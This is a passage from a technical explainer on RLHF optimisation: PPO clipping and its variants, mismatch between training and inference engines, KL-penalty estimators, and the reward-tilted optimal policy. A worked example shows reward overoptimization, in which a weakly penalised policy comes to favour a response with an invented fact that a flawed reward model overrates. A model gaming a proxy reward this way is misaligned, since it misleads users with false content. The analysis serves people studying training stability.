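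The results give more support to the criticism that clipping ratios holds rare tokens back too much than to the criticism that it lets common tokens move too far. In most of these runs, Divergence PPO, which limits how much probability moves, had a threshold of 0.2. A ratio clip at 0.8 stops a token from being pushed down once it has lost a fifth of its starting probability, a loss of at most 0.2. Divergence PPO at that threshold therefore never blocks a decrease that the clip would allow, and it is looser on almost all increases. Its advantage must come mainly from letting rare tokens move further, and hardly at all from holding common ones back.

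Qi and colleagues also tested Divergence PPO with a learned reward model on two chat models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, and it reached higher reward than GRPO on both. They then evaluated a 4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model compares responses, with a correction for length. After 150 steps, the win rate had risen from 59% to 81% with Divergence PPO and to 77% with GRPO. Later versions reached higher reward but scored lower on the benchmark, and limiting each update doesn't prevent that decline. Both methods limit each update, so the experiment doesn't test whether human-feedback training needs such a limit.

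### Smooth penalties and whole passages

PPO and Divergence PPO both switch a token's gradient off abruptly at a boundary and do nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues use the same measure of probability moved but change the gradient gradually. They multiply it by

$$1 - \frac{|p-q|}{\delta} \;\text{ if the token is moving away from } p, \qquad 1 + \frac{|p-q|}{\delta} \;\text{ if it is moving back.}$$

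The first factor is negative beyond the threshold $\delta$, so the gradient pulls the token's probability back. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best alternative in the six maths settings tested. Training with ratio clipping often collapsed, especially at very low numerical precision.

They attribute the difference to the pull from beyond the boundary, but the reported setting is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They set $\delta$ to 12.5, and a probability can never move by more than 1. If that value goes into the formula as written, the multiplier always lies between 0.92 and 1.08, so the pull never occurs and the method differs only slightly from having no limit.

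Çağatan and colleagues use a smooth penalty on the ratio itself. In their maths experiments, it extended the range of stable training, but at 16 passes over each batch the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models still broke down, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable. They also trained Llama-3-8B with human-feedback rewards. With clipping, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off as responses grew longer, whereas with the penalty it rose more slowly and response length stayed steady. The clipped runs didn't collapse, so the choice of method affected what the model learned more than whether training stayed stable.

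A different objection is that PPO checks tokens one at a time. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.01 times as probable, every one passes the clip, but the passage as a whole has become 2.7 times as probable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, multiply the ratios from the start of the response up to each token and limit the product $R$ instead. They measure its distance from 1 as

$$\phi(R) = R - 1 - \ln R$$

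The average of $\phi(R)$ over passages from the sampling policy equals the KL divergence of the sampling policy from the current one over passages of that length. The method allows larger changes in probability for longer passages and for improbable text. At the paper's settings, a 100-token passage with a typical probability of 0.8 per token can become about 1.9 times as probable before the method stops rewarding further increases. The passage in the earlier example would exceed the limit.

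One study trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with eight gradient steps per batch and ran each method three times. On four competition benchmarks, its method averaged 39.3%, against 28.7% for GRPO and 35.5% for DAPO, a recipe that includes Clip-Higher. These scores are better evidence about accuracy than about stability, because they come from each run's best checkpoint on the benchmarks themselves, so a later collapse would not lower them.

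Developers haven't settled on one approach. According to the same paper, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token's ratio separately, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use a single ratio for the whole response.

### One model, two engines

At the start of each batch, every probability ratio should be 1, but in most current systems it isn't, because two different programs run the model. A fast inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the responses, and a training engine, such as Megatron, computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities.

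Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the gap to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the engines add numbers. The order matters because computers round the results, and a language model does billions of such operations for every token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives about 1.008.

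The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A rounding difference can change which experts are chosen, so that the training and inference engines run different parts of the model. One remedy is to record which experts the inference engine used and make the training engine use the same ones. In Li, Wu and colleagues' maths experiments, this raised the average score of GRPO with Clip-Higher from 34.0% to 36.4%.

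The full change in a token's probability since sampling is therefore the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{change from training}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

Many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training engine and clip only the ratio of the new probability to the recomputed one. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 2%, the training engine gives it 3% with the same weights, and training then raises it to 3.5%. The ratio of 3.5% to 3% is about 1.17, which is inside the clip range, but the new probability is 1.75 times the one the inference engine gave.

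In a small maths test by Qi and colleagues, this choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the choice between a ratio and a divergence. A version of PPO that clipped only the first factor collapsed as the mismatch grew. Divergence PPO, otherwise stable, also collapsed when they switched it to recomputed probabilities. They do not list GRPO with the clip on the full ratio among the runs that collapsed. Using the inference engine's recorded probabilities also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter, because the program no longer has to recompute them.

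### Long agent runs and masking

The gap is larger for models that work as agents, calling tools and reading the results over many turns, because their responses are long and small differences can accumulate. If the two engines differed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token response would differ by a factor of 2.7, and for a 10,000-token response by a factor of about 22,000. Real differences partly cancel, but they can still add up to more in a longer response.

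Agent tasks also take very different amounts of time, and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle. Many systems therefore sample asynchronously, with the inference engine generating responses while the training engine updates the weights. Some responses then come from a policy several updates old, and a long one may begin under one version and finish under another. Lambert considers drift from the sampling policy the main danger in this kind of training, ahead of drift from the original model. He reports that instability in the terminal-agent project TMax was absent below 5 turns and grew past 10.

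The standard correction weights each token by the mismatch ratio, so that tokens the inference engine produced too rarely count for more. But a few tokens can have very large ratios. For one mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weighting raised the theoretical limit on the gradient's noise to more than twenty times its value without weighting. Practical methods therefore cap the ratio or discard the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

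IcePop, a rule introduced by the developers of the Ling models and also used in GLM-5, sets a lower and an upper limit on each token's mismatch ratio. A token within the limits is weighted by its ratio, and a token outside them contributes no gradient. With illustrative limits of 0.5 and 2, a token with a ratio of 3 would get a weight of 0, whereas capping the ratio at 2 would give it a weight of 2. Unlike PPO's clip, IcePop doesn't depend on the advantage, because it treats a large disagreement between the engines as a sign that the sample is unreliable.

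Moonshot AI's Kimi models limit the logarithm of the ratio to an interval. Lambert groups this method with IcePop because both mask gradients instead of clipping them. Doubling a probability and halving it each change its logarithm by 0.69, so an interval symmetric around zero treats them alike. PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 is not symmetric on this scale.

Fixed limits on the mismatch ratio have the same weakness as PPO's clip. Yu and colleagues show that if the engines disagree about a token's odds by a factor $k$, the mismatch ratio is

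$$p + (1-p)\,k$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token. With $k = 3$, the ratio is 2.8 for a token at 10% and only 1.02 for one at 99%. A fixed range would discard the first and keep the second, although the engines disagree equally about both. In the authors' measurements, the typical size of the disagreement hardly depended on how confident the model was, so fixed limits fall mainly on the tokens where the model was unsure.

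Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant they choose (unrelated to the one in advantage estimation), so the cap is tighter for high-probability tokens. On all three mixture-of-experts models they trained, this method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared, across five maths benchmarks with verifiable rewards. Qi and colleagues, however, found that capping made training collapse sooner. They capped the full ratio at 3, including the part that came from training, while Yu and colleagues cap only the mismatch and leave the part from training to PPO's clip.

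## How is the model tied to the original model?

A KL penalty ties the policy to the frozen original model. The penalty is older than PPO, and researchers first used it on sequence models much smaller than today's.

### From melodies to human feedback

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted to improve a neural network that composed melodies one note at a time. It had learned from existing music, but its melodies wandered and often got stuck repeating one note. They wrote a reward based on rules of music theory and trained the network on it with variants of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that predicts how much reward each action will lead to. They also kept a frozen copy of the network from before this training, which supplied the probability it gave each note.

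The objective came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a given policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \tfrac{1}{c}\,r(s_t,a_t) + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the frozen network, $\pi$ is the network being trained and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying the expression by $c$ gives the reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence, so $c$ is equivalent to β in RLHF.

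Jaques and colleagues wanted the reward to correct certain faults and the rest to come from the data, because they didn't trust hand-written rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. They also wanted varied output. In earlier systems, pretraining had only provided a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Listeners found the melodies from their method more pleasing than the original network's, and the same method helped a network that writes molecules as text to produce more valid ones.

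The two limits in RLHF are closely related. An earlier method, Ψ-learning, penalises divergence from the previous iteration's policy, which limits how far each update moves the model, much as TRPO does. Jaques and colleagues generalised this method and replaced the previous policy with a frozen pretrained model. The same formula can therefore limit the change in a single update or over a whole run, depending on which policy it measures divergence from.

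Jaques later trained chatbots on recorded conversations, using signs of a positive human response as the reward. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), people rated the chatbots with KL control significantly higher than the alternatives. These chatbots' language stayed realistic but became more polite and cheerful.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two papers and combined it with PPO and a reward model trained on human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues did the same for summaries, using their supervised model as the original. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026.

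### The reasons given at the time

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty, one of which was to act as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping probability spread over several options. The $-\log \pi$ term provides this bonus. Suppose again that the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and that both would earn the same score. A policy that drops one token has a divergence of 0.69 nats, while one that keeps the even split has none. With only the $\log p$ term, the two policies would do equally well. The simplest variant that Jaques and colleagues tried had only that term, and it learned to favor a single best note at every step.

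The KL penalty rewards only variety that the original model had, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus rewards any variety, including random tokens. The incentive is mild. If the original model gave two tokens a 50% probability each, dropping one of them would lower the reward by only 0.07 points with β at 0.1.

Another purpose was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues also tried to extend that range by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest output and retraining the reward model 19 times. This was important for summarisation but made little difference in their simpler tasks.

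The last purpose applied only to those simpler tasks, in which the policy continued an excerpt from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty was therefore part of the task definition, and training would have needed it even with a perfect model of the style judgments.

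Stiennon and colleagues gave only the first two purposes. Neither group listed preserving the model's abilities at other tasks. Jaques and colleagues wanted to retain what the network had learned from data, but they meant its knowledge of melodies or molecules, the same things they were training it to produce.

### What each token costs

Both OpenAI papers subtract the penalty from the reward model's score:

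$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each token. The reward at token $t$ is then

$$R_t = -\beta\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

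To compute this, the program runs the original model over the finished response and records the probability that model would have given to each token the policy sampled.

Suppose someone asks whether a museum is open on Mondays and the policy answers "Yes, absolutely!" The reward model scores the answer 1.2, and β is 0.1. With invented log-probabilities, the calculation is:

| Token | Log-prob., policy | Log-prob., original | Difference | Penalty | Reward at this token | Total from here on |
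|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| , | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.75 |
| absolutely | −0.7 | −3.7 | 3.0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| ! | −0.2 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 1.04 |
| (end of response) | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.20 − 0.04 = +1.16 | 1.16 |

The differences add up to 5 nats, so the policy is about 150 times as likely as the original model to write this answer. The total penalty is 0.5, which leaves a reward of 0.7. Most of the penalty comes from "absolutely", which has a probability of 50% under the policy and 2.5% under the original model. The comma reduces the penalty a little because the policy was slightly less likely than the original model to write it. The penalty can be negative for a single token, but its average over everything the policy might write is never negative.

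The reward model's score is added at the last token, but it counts towards the total for every earlier token. Each token's total also includes the penalties for later tokens. For example, the total in the row for "Absolutely" includes its own penalty of 0.30 and the 0.12 penalty for the exclamation mark, which "Absolutely" makes more likely.

### Aiming for a chosen divergence

A fixed β sets the price of each nat but not how many nats the policy will use. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

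$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\Big(1 + 0.1\;\text{clip}\big(D/D^{*} - 1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\big)\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the measured divergence, $D^{*}$ is the target, and $D/D^{*} - 1$ is the error. If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the divergence is 50% above target, an error of 0.5. The clip function caps this error at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 3 nats, the error of −0.5 is capped at −0.2 and β falls by 2%.

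β changes slowly, taking 35 batches to double even if the divergence stays far above the target. The adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper could double β after a single update, but it controlled the change within each batch. The distance from the original model builds up over the whole run, so β can be adjusted more gradually. A style run had about 2,000 batches, enough for β to change a great deal.

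The target applies to the whole response, so it is stricter per token for longer responses. A target of six nats averages a quarter of a nat per token over a 24-token continuation and an eighth over a 48-token summary.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The controller needs a measured divergence, but nobody can calculate the exact value for whole responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Programs instead average some quantity over responses that the policy has written. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such quantities. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, they are

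$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first is the log ratio from the table above. Its average over many samples is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values are often negative and largely cancel out, which makes the average noisy. The second is never negative and less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong.

The third adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. Under the policy's own sampling, $u$ averages 1, so the addition doesn't change the mean. It does cancel much of the noise, because $u$ tends to be high when $k_1$ is low. Since $\log u$ never exceeds $u - 1$, $k_3$ is never negative either. For the museum answer:

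| | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | −0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| "absolutely" | 3.00 | 4.50 | 2.05 |
| Whole response | 5.00 | 5.43 | 2.73 |

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions with the same width. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while that of $k_2$ and $k_3$ was 1.42 times. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. At a true divergence of 0.5 nats, $k_1$ was only slightly noisier than the others, and $k_2$ was off by 25%. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better.

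Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, found a case where it is much worse. They sampled from a normal distribution only a fifth as wide as the reference. The true divergence was 1.13 nats, and $k_1$ came within 0.01 of it in each of four trials with 10,000 samples. The $k_3$ estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and their standard deviation was between 1.5 and 27. The sampling distribution almost never produced the values for which $u$ is enormous, so the estimate usually missed them. Reinforcement learning often narrows a policy in a similar way. (A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the variance can't be infinite as it is for these normal distributions, but it can be very large.)

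Another way to reduce the noise is to use the probabilities that both models give to every possible next token at each position. From these, a program can calculate the exact divergence for that token, so it needs samples only for the text before it. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops an estimator of this kind.

### In the reward or in the loss

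PPO normally puts $k_1$ in the reward, as in the museum example. The program treats each penalty as a fixed number and never differentiates it. GRPO instead adds $k_3$ to the loss, which the gradient steps minimise, and differentiates $k_3$ directly. The two methods push the policy in different directions, even though they look like minor variations on one penalty.

They differ because changing the policy alters the average of any quantity $k$ in two ways. It changes which responses the policy writes, and it changes the value of $k$ for each response:

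$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]}_{\text{which responses appear}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big]}_{\text{the value for each response}}$$

Putting $k$ in the reward gives only the first part, while putting it in the loss gives only the second, because automatic differentiation doesn't differentiate through the sampling.

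For $k_1$, the second part is zero. The original model is fixed, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi(y)$, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The first part is therefore the whole gradient, so using $k_1$ in the reward is correct. Using $k_1$ in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise.

For $k_3$, neither part of the gradient is correct alone. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the second part is the gradient of the opposite divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Training with $k_3$ in the loss still moves the policy towards the original model, but it reaches a different balance between reward and closeness. The two parts add up to the true gradient, so the first part is the true gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence. Training with $k_3$ in the reward therefore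 lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and raises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

Liu and colleagues compare these versions by the number that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ for each sample. A positive number lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it. For a token whose probability has changed by a factor of 20, the numbers are:

| Version | Policy makes it 20 times as likely as the original | Policy makes it a twentieth as likely |
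|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.95 | −19 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 1 | 1 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 2.05 | 16 |

GRPO's version cannot exceed 1 for a token that has become too probable. At 1,000 times the original probability, it is only 1.0, while $k_1$ in the reward reaches 6.9. It therefore only weakly restrains the policy from overusing tokens that the original model rarely wrote, which is the kind of change that RLHF's penalty penalizes most heavily. For tokens that have become too rare, the push is very strong but seldom occurs, because the policy hardly ever samples them. With $k_3$ in the reward, the push on these tokens has the wrong sign and makes them even rarer.

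The table also shows that $k_2$ in the loss matches $k_1$ in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove this for samples from the current policy, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. Code usually computes the loss token by token, and Tang and Munos point out that this ignores each token's effect on later ones. In the museum example, the loss for the exclamation mark would never penalize "absolutely". So for long responses, the two versions differ unless the program applies $k_2$ to the log ratio of the whole response.

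Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these versions on maths problems with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Version | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable | Best scores |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable | Lower scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable at several values of β | Similar to no penalty when stable |
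| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | |

At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. The average relative gain was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% in maths and 4% in the sciences.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 7,300 maths problems and also found that putting $k_1$ in the loss had almost the same effect as using no penalty. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the run with $k_1$ in the loss ended further from the original than the run with no penalty. At the same β, $k_2$ in the loss kept the model closer to the original than $k_3$ did, although the model trained with $k_3$ sometimes earned more reward early on.

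The mathematics predicts both the collapses and the useless penalty, so both should also occur in human-feedback training. The ranking of the two stable versions is less certain, because the same value of β gives them different strengths and all these experiments used verifiable rewards.

### Both limits in one update

In PPO, the penalty helps decide which way a token's probability should move, and the clip then limits how far it moves in one batch. Suppose the policy also answered the museum question with "Yes, it is." The reward model gives this answer 0.9, and its log ratio is only 0.5 nats. For simplicity, take each answer's advantage to be its distance from the average of the two:

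| Answer | Score | Advantage without penalty | Score minus penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, absolutely! | 1.2 | +0.15 | 0.70 | −0.075 |
| Yes, it is. | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.85 | +0.075 |

The penalty has reversed the signs, so training will make "absolutely" less common instead of more common. The advantage, which includes the penalty, then goes into PPO's clipped objective.

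The sampling policy gave "absolutely" a probability of 50%, while the original model gave it only 2.5%. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the word's own gradient once its probability falls below 40%. In the next batch, the log ratio between the new sampling policy and the original model would be about 2.8 nats for "absolutely" instead of 3.0, so the word's penalty would be slightly smaller.

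At the start of a run, neither the clip nor the penalty has any effect, because the policy is still identical to both the original model and the sampling policy. The clip can take effect during the first batch, but the penalty doesn't affect the policy until the second batch, because PPO programs normally calculate it once per batch, from the probabilities at sampling time.

When the penalty is in the loss, the clip does not apply to it. If the clip has removed a token's reward gradient, the penalty can still change that token's probability, and it responds to every gradient step. The drawback is that the policy gradually moves away from the one that generated the batch. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the $k_3$ estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy it is measuring. After the first gradient step, the batch no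 longer meets that condition. Liu and colleagues say that most programs omit the necessary correction, which is to weight the penalty by the probability ratio, as PPO does for the reward. They suggest either putting the penalty back into the advantage or giving it a separate clip.

The strength of the penalty can also depend on whether the program subtracts it before or after rescaling the rewards. Many programs rescale rewards by dividing them by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the program rescales only the reward model's scores, the scores double while the penalty stays the same, which has the same effect as halving β. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses to one prompt, so the balance between reward and penalty varies from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four rewards alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Rescaling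 turns these negligible differences into advantages of about −0.87 and +0.87, which can easily outweigh the penalty. For PPO, they recommend subtracting the penalty before any rescaling.

The penalty can also help keep training stable, which is usually the purpose of the clip. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with asynchronous sampling. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a β of only 0.005, both with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, even though neither gives the exact gradient when the samples are out of date.

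## What policy does the penalty lead to?

For a given reward model, original model and β, exactly one policy maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, and a short formula describes it. Nobody can compute this policy in full for a language model, because the formula contains a sum over every possible response. But the formula still shows what training aims at and what happens when the reward model is wrong.

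### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt $x$, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative for each response's probability to zero:

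$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the probability gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the total 1 again. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference". (Direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.)

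The formula also gives the reward in terms of the optimum: $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the original model's probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. The penalty uses the KL divergence from the policy to the original model instead.

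Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reward model badly overrates the one that contains an invented fact:

| Response | Original probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented | 0.01 | 3 | −1 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. The products are 0.700, 0.788 and 0.201, which add up to 1.689, so the optimal probabilities are 41%, 47% and 12%. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

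| β | Vague | Helpful | Invented | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.653 | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.391 | 0.037 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.07 | −0.28 | 2.2 |
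| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 4.6 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table as β falls. The true reward peaks at about 0.37, near β = 1.35, and below about β = 0.8 the optimal policy has a lower true reward than the untrained model. This is reward overoptimization, which researchers have also measured in real training runs. A weak penalty does harm here because the invented response, though rare at first, has the largest multiplier.

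### The original model as a prior

In Bayesian inference, a prior gives the probability of each possibility before any evidence. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling gives the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for $\pi^*$ has this form, with the original model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood.

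The derivation treats $\exp(r)$ as the probability that a response is "optimal", so rewards cannot be above zero. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the example meets this condition and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At β = 1, the likelihoods are then 0.050, 0.135 and 1. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.035, 0.039 and 0.010, which rescale to 41%, 47% and 12%, as before.

Without the penalty, the prior no longer affects the best policy, which gives the highest-scoring response every time. In the example, that is the invented response. With the penalty at β = 1, that policy would score $3 - 4.6 = -1.6$, well below the original model's 0.32.

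Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward model would not prevent this collapse. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would still give the helpful response every time, which they also consider a failure because a language model should represent a range of possible texts. Some readers of the blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, disagreed. One argued that the best action is not random, and that developers who want varied output should reward variety directly.

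The objection is persuasive for questions with one good answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that people may care only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is and helps methods that compare several samples. The prior is more clearly useful when the reward model is flawed. In the example, the original model's 1% counts against a response that the reward model overrates. This helps only if rare responses tend to be bad. If the third response deserved its 3 points, the penalty would hold back an improvement.

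Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on settings such as β, which determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. The Bradley–Terry model gives one way to interpret β. If one response scores a point higher than another, the model's predicted odds that a person will prefer it are 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the original model's odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the other by the same factor. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, which is equivalent to counting the same judgment ten times.

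### When training stops early

The posterior is where training would end if it ran to completion with a model flexible enough to represent it. Most runs stop sooner. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the identity above to measure the shortfall of any policy:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

At β = 0.5, the original model in the example falls 0.64 short of the optimum's value, so it is 1.29 nats from the optimum. The identity gives the remaining distance, but not which responses a partly trained policy favours.

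That depends on the update rule. Suppose the three probabilities come from three adjustable numbers through a softmax, as a language model's token probabilities do. Five steps of exact gradient ascent on the penalised objective, with β = 0.5 and a step size of 1, give the policy in the first row:

| Policy | Vague | Helpful | Invented | Expected true reward | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
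| Five steps towards the β = 0.5 optimum | 0.353 | 0.634 | 0.013 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | −0.28 | 2.2 |

The half-trained policy has a higher true reward than the optimal policy for any β. The gradient for each response is proportional to its current probability, so the probability of the invented response hardly changes at first, even though that response has the highest score. It becomes the dominant response only after dozens more steps. Stopping early is therefore different from choosing a larger β, and in this example it works better.

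TRPO uses a different update rule, which corrects the gradient for the curvature of the KL divergence. In this example, small steps along the corrected gradient would pass through the optimal policies for ever smaller values of β, so stopping early would be equivalent to a Bayesian update on weaker evidence. PPO follows ordinary gradients through weights that all responses share, so neither calculation describes it exactly. The Bayesian interpretation is exact for the objective but only approximate for a model whose training stopped early.

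Jacob Hilton raised a related objection in the blog post's comments. Because RLHF changed the policy only a little, he expected any sensible way of controlling the change to work, including well-tuned PPO with no KL penalty. If so, the success of short runs is weak evidence for the Bayesian account.

In RLHF runs by Bai and colleagues, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues mention this pattern, which their account doesn't yet explain. For small changes, the formula predicts it. If the rewards have variance $\sigma^2$ under the original model, the optimal policy gains about $\sigma^2/\beta$ in reward and moves about $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats from the original, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. It remains unclear why the pattern would hold throughout a run that has not reached its optimum.

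A more direct test would measure how far a trained policy is from $\pi^*$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) develops upper and lower bounds on $\log Z$ that make this possible when an exact sample from $\pi^*$ is available. The method estimates the divergence in both directions, which can show whether PPO has dropped some kinds of response that $\pi^*$ includes.

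### Responses the original model almost never gives

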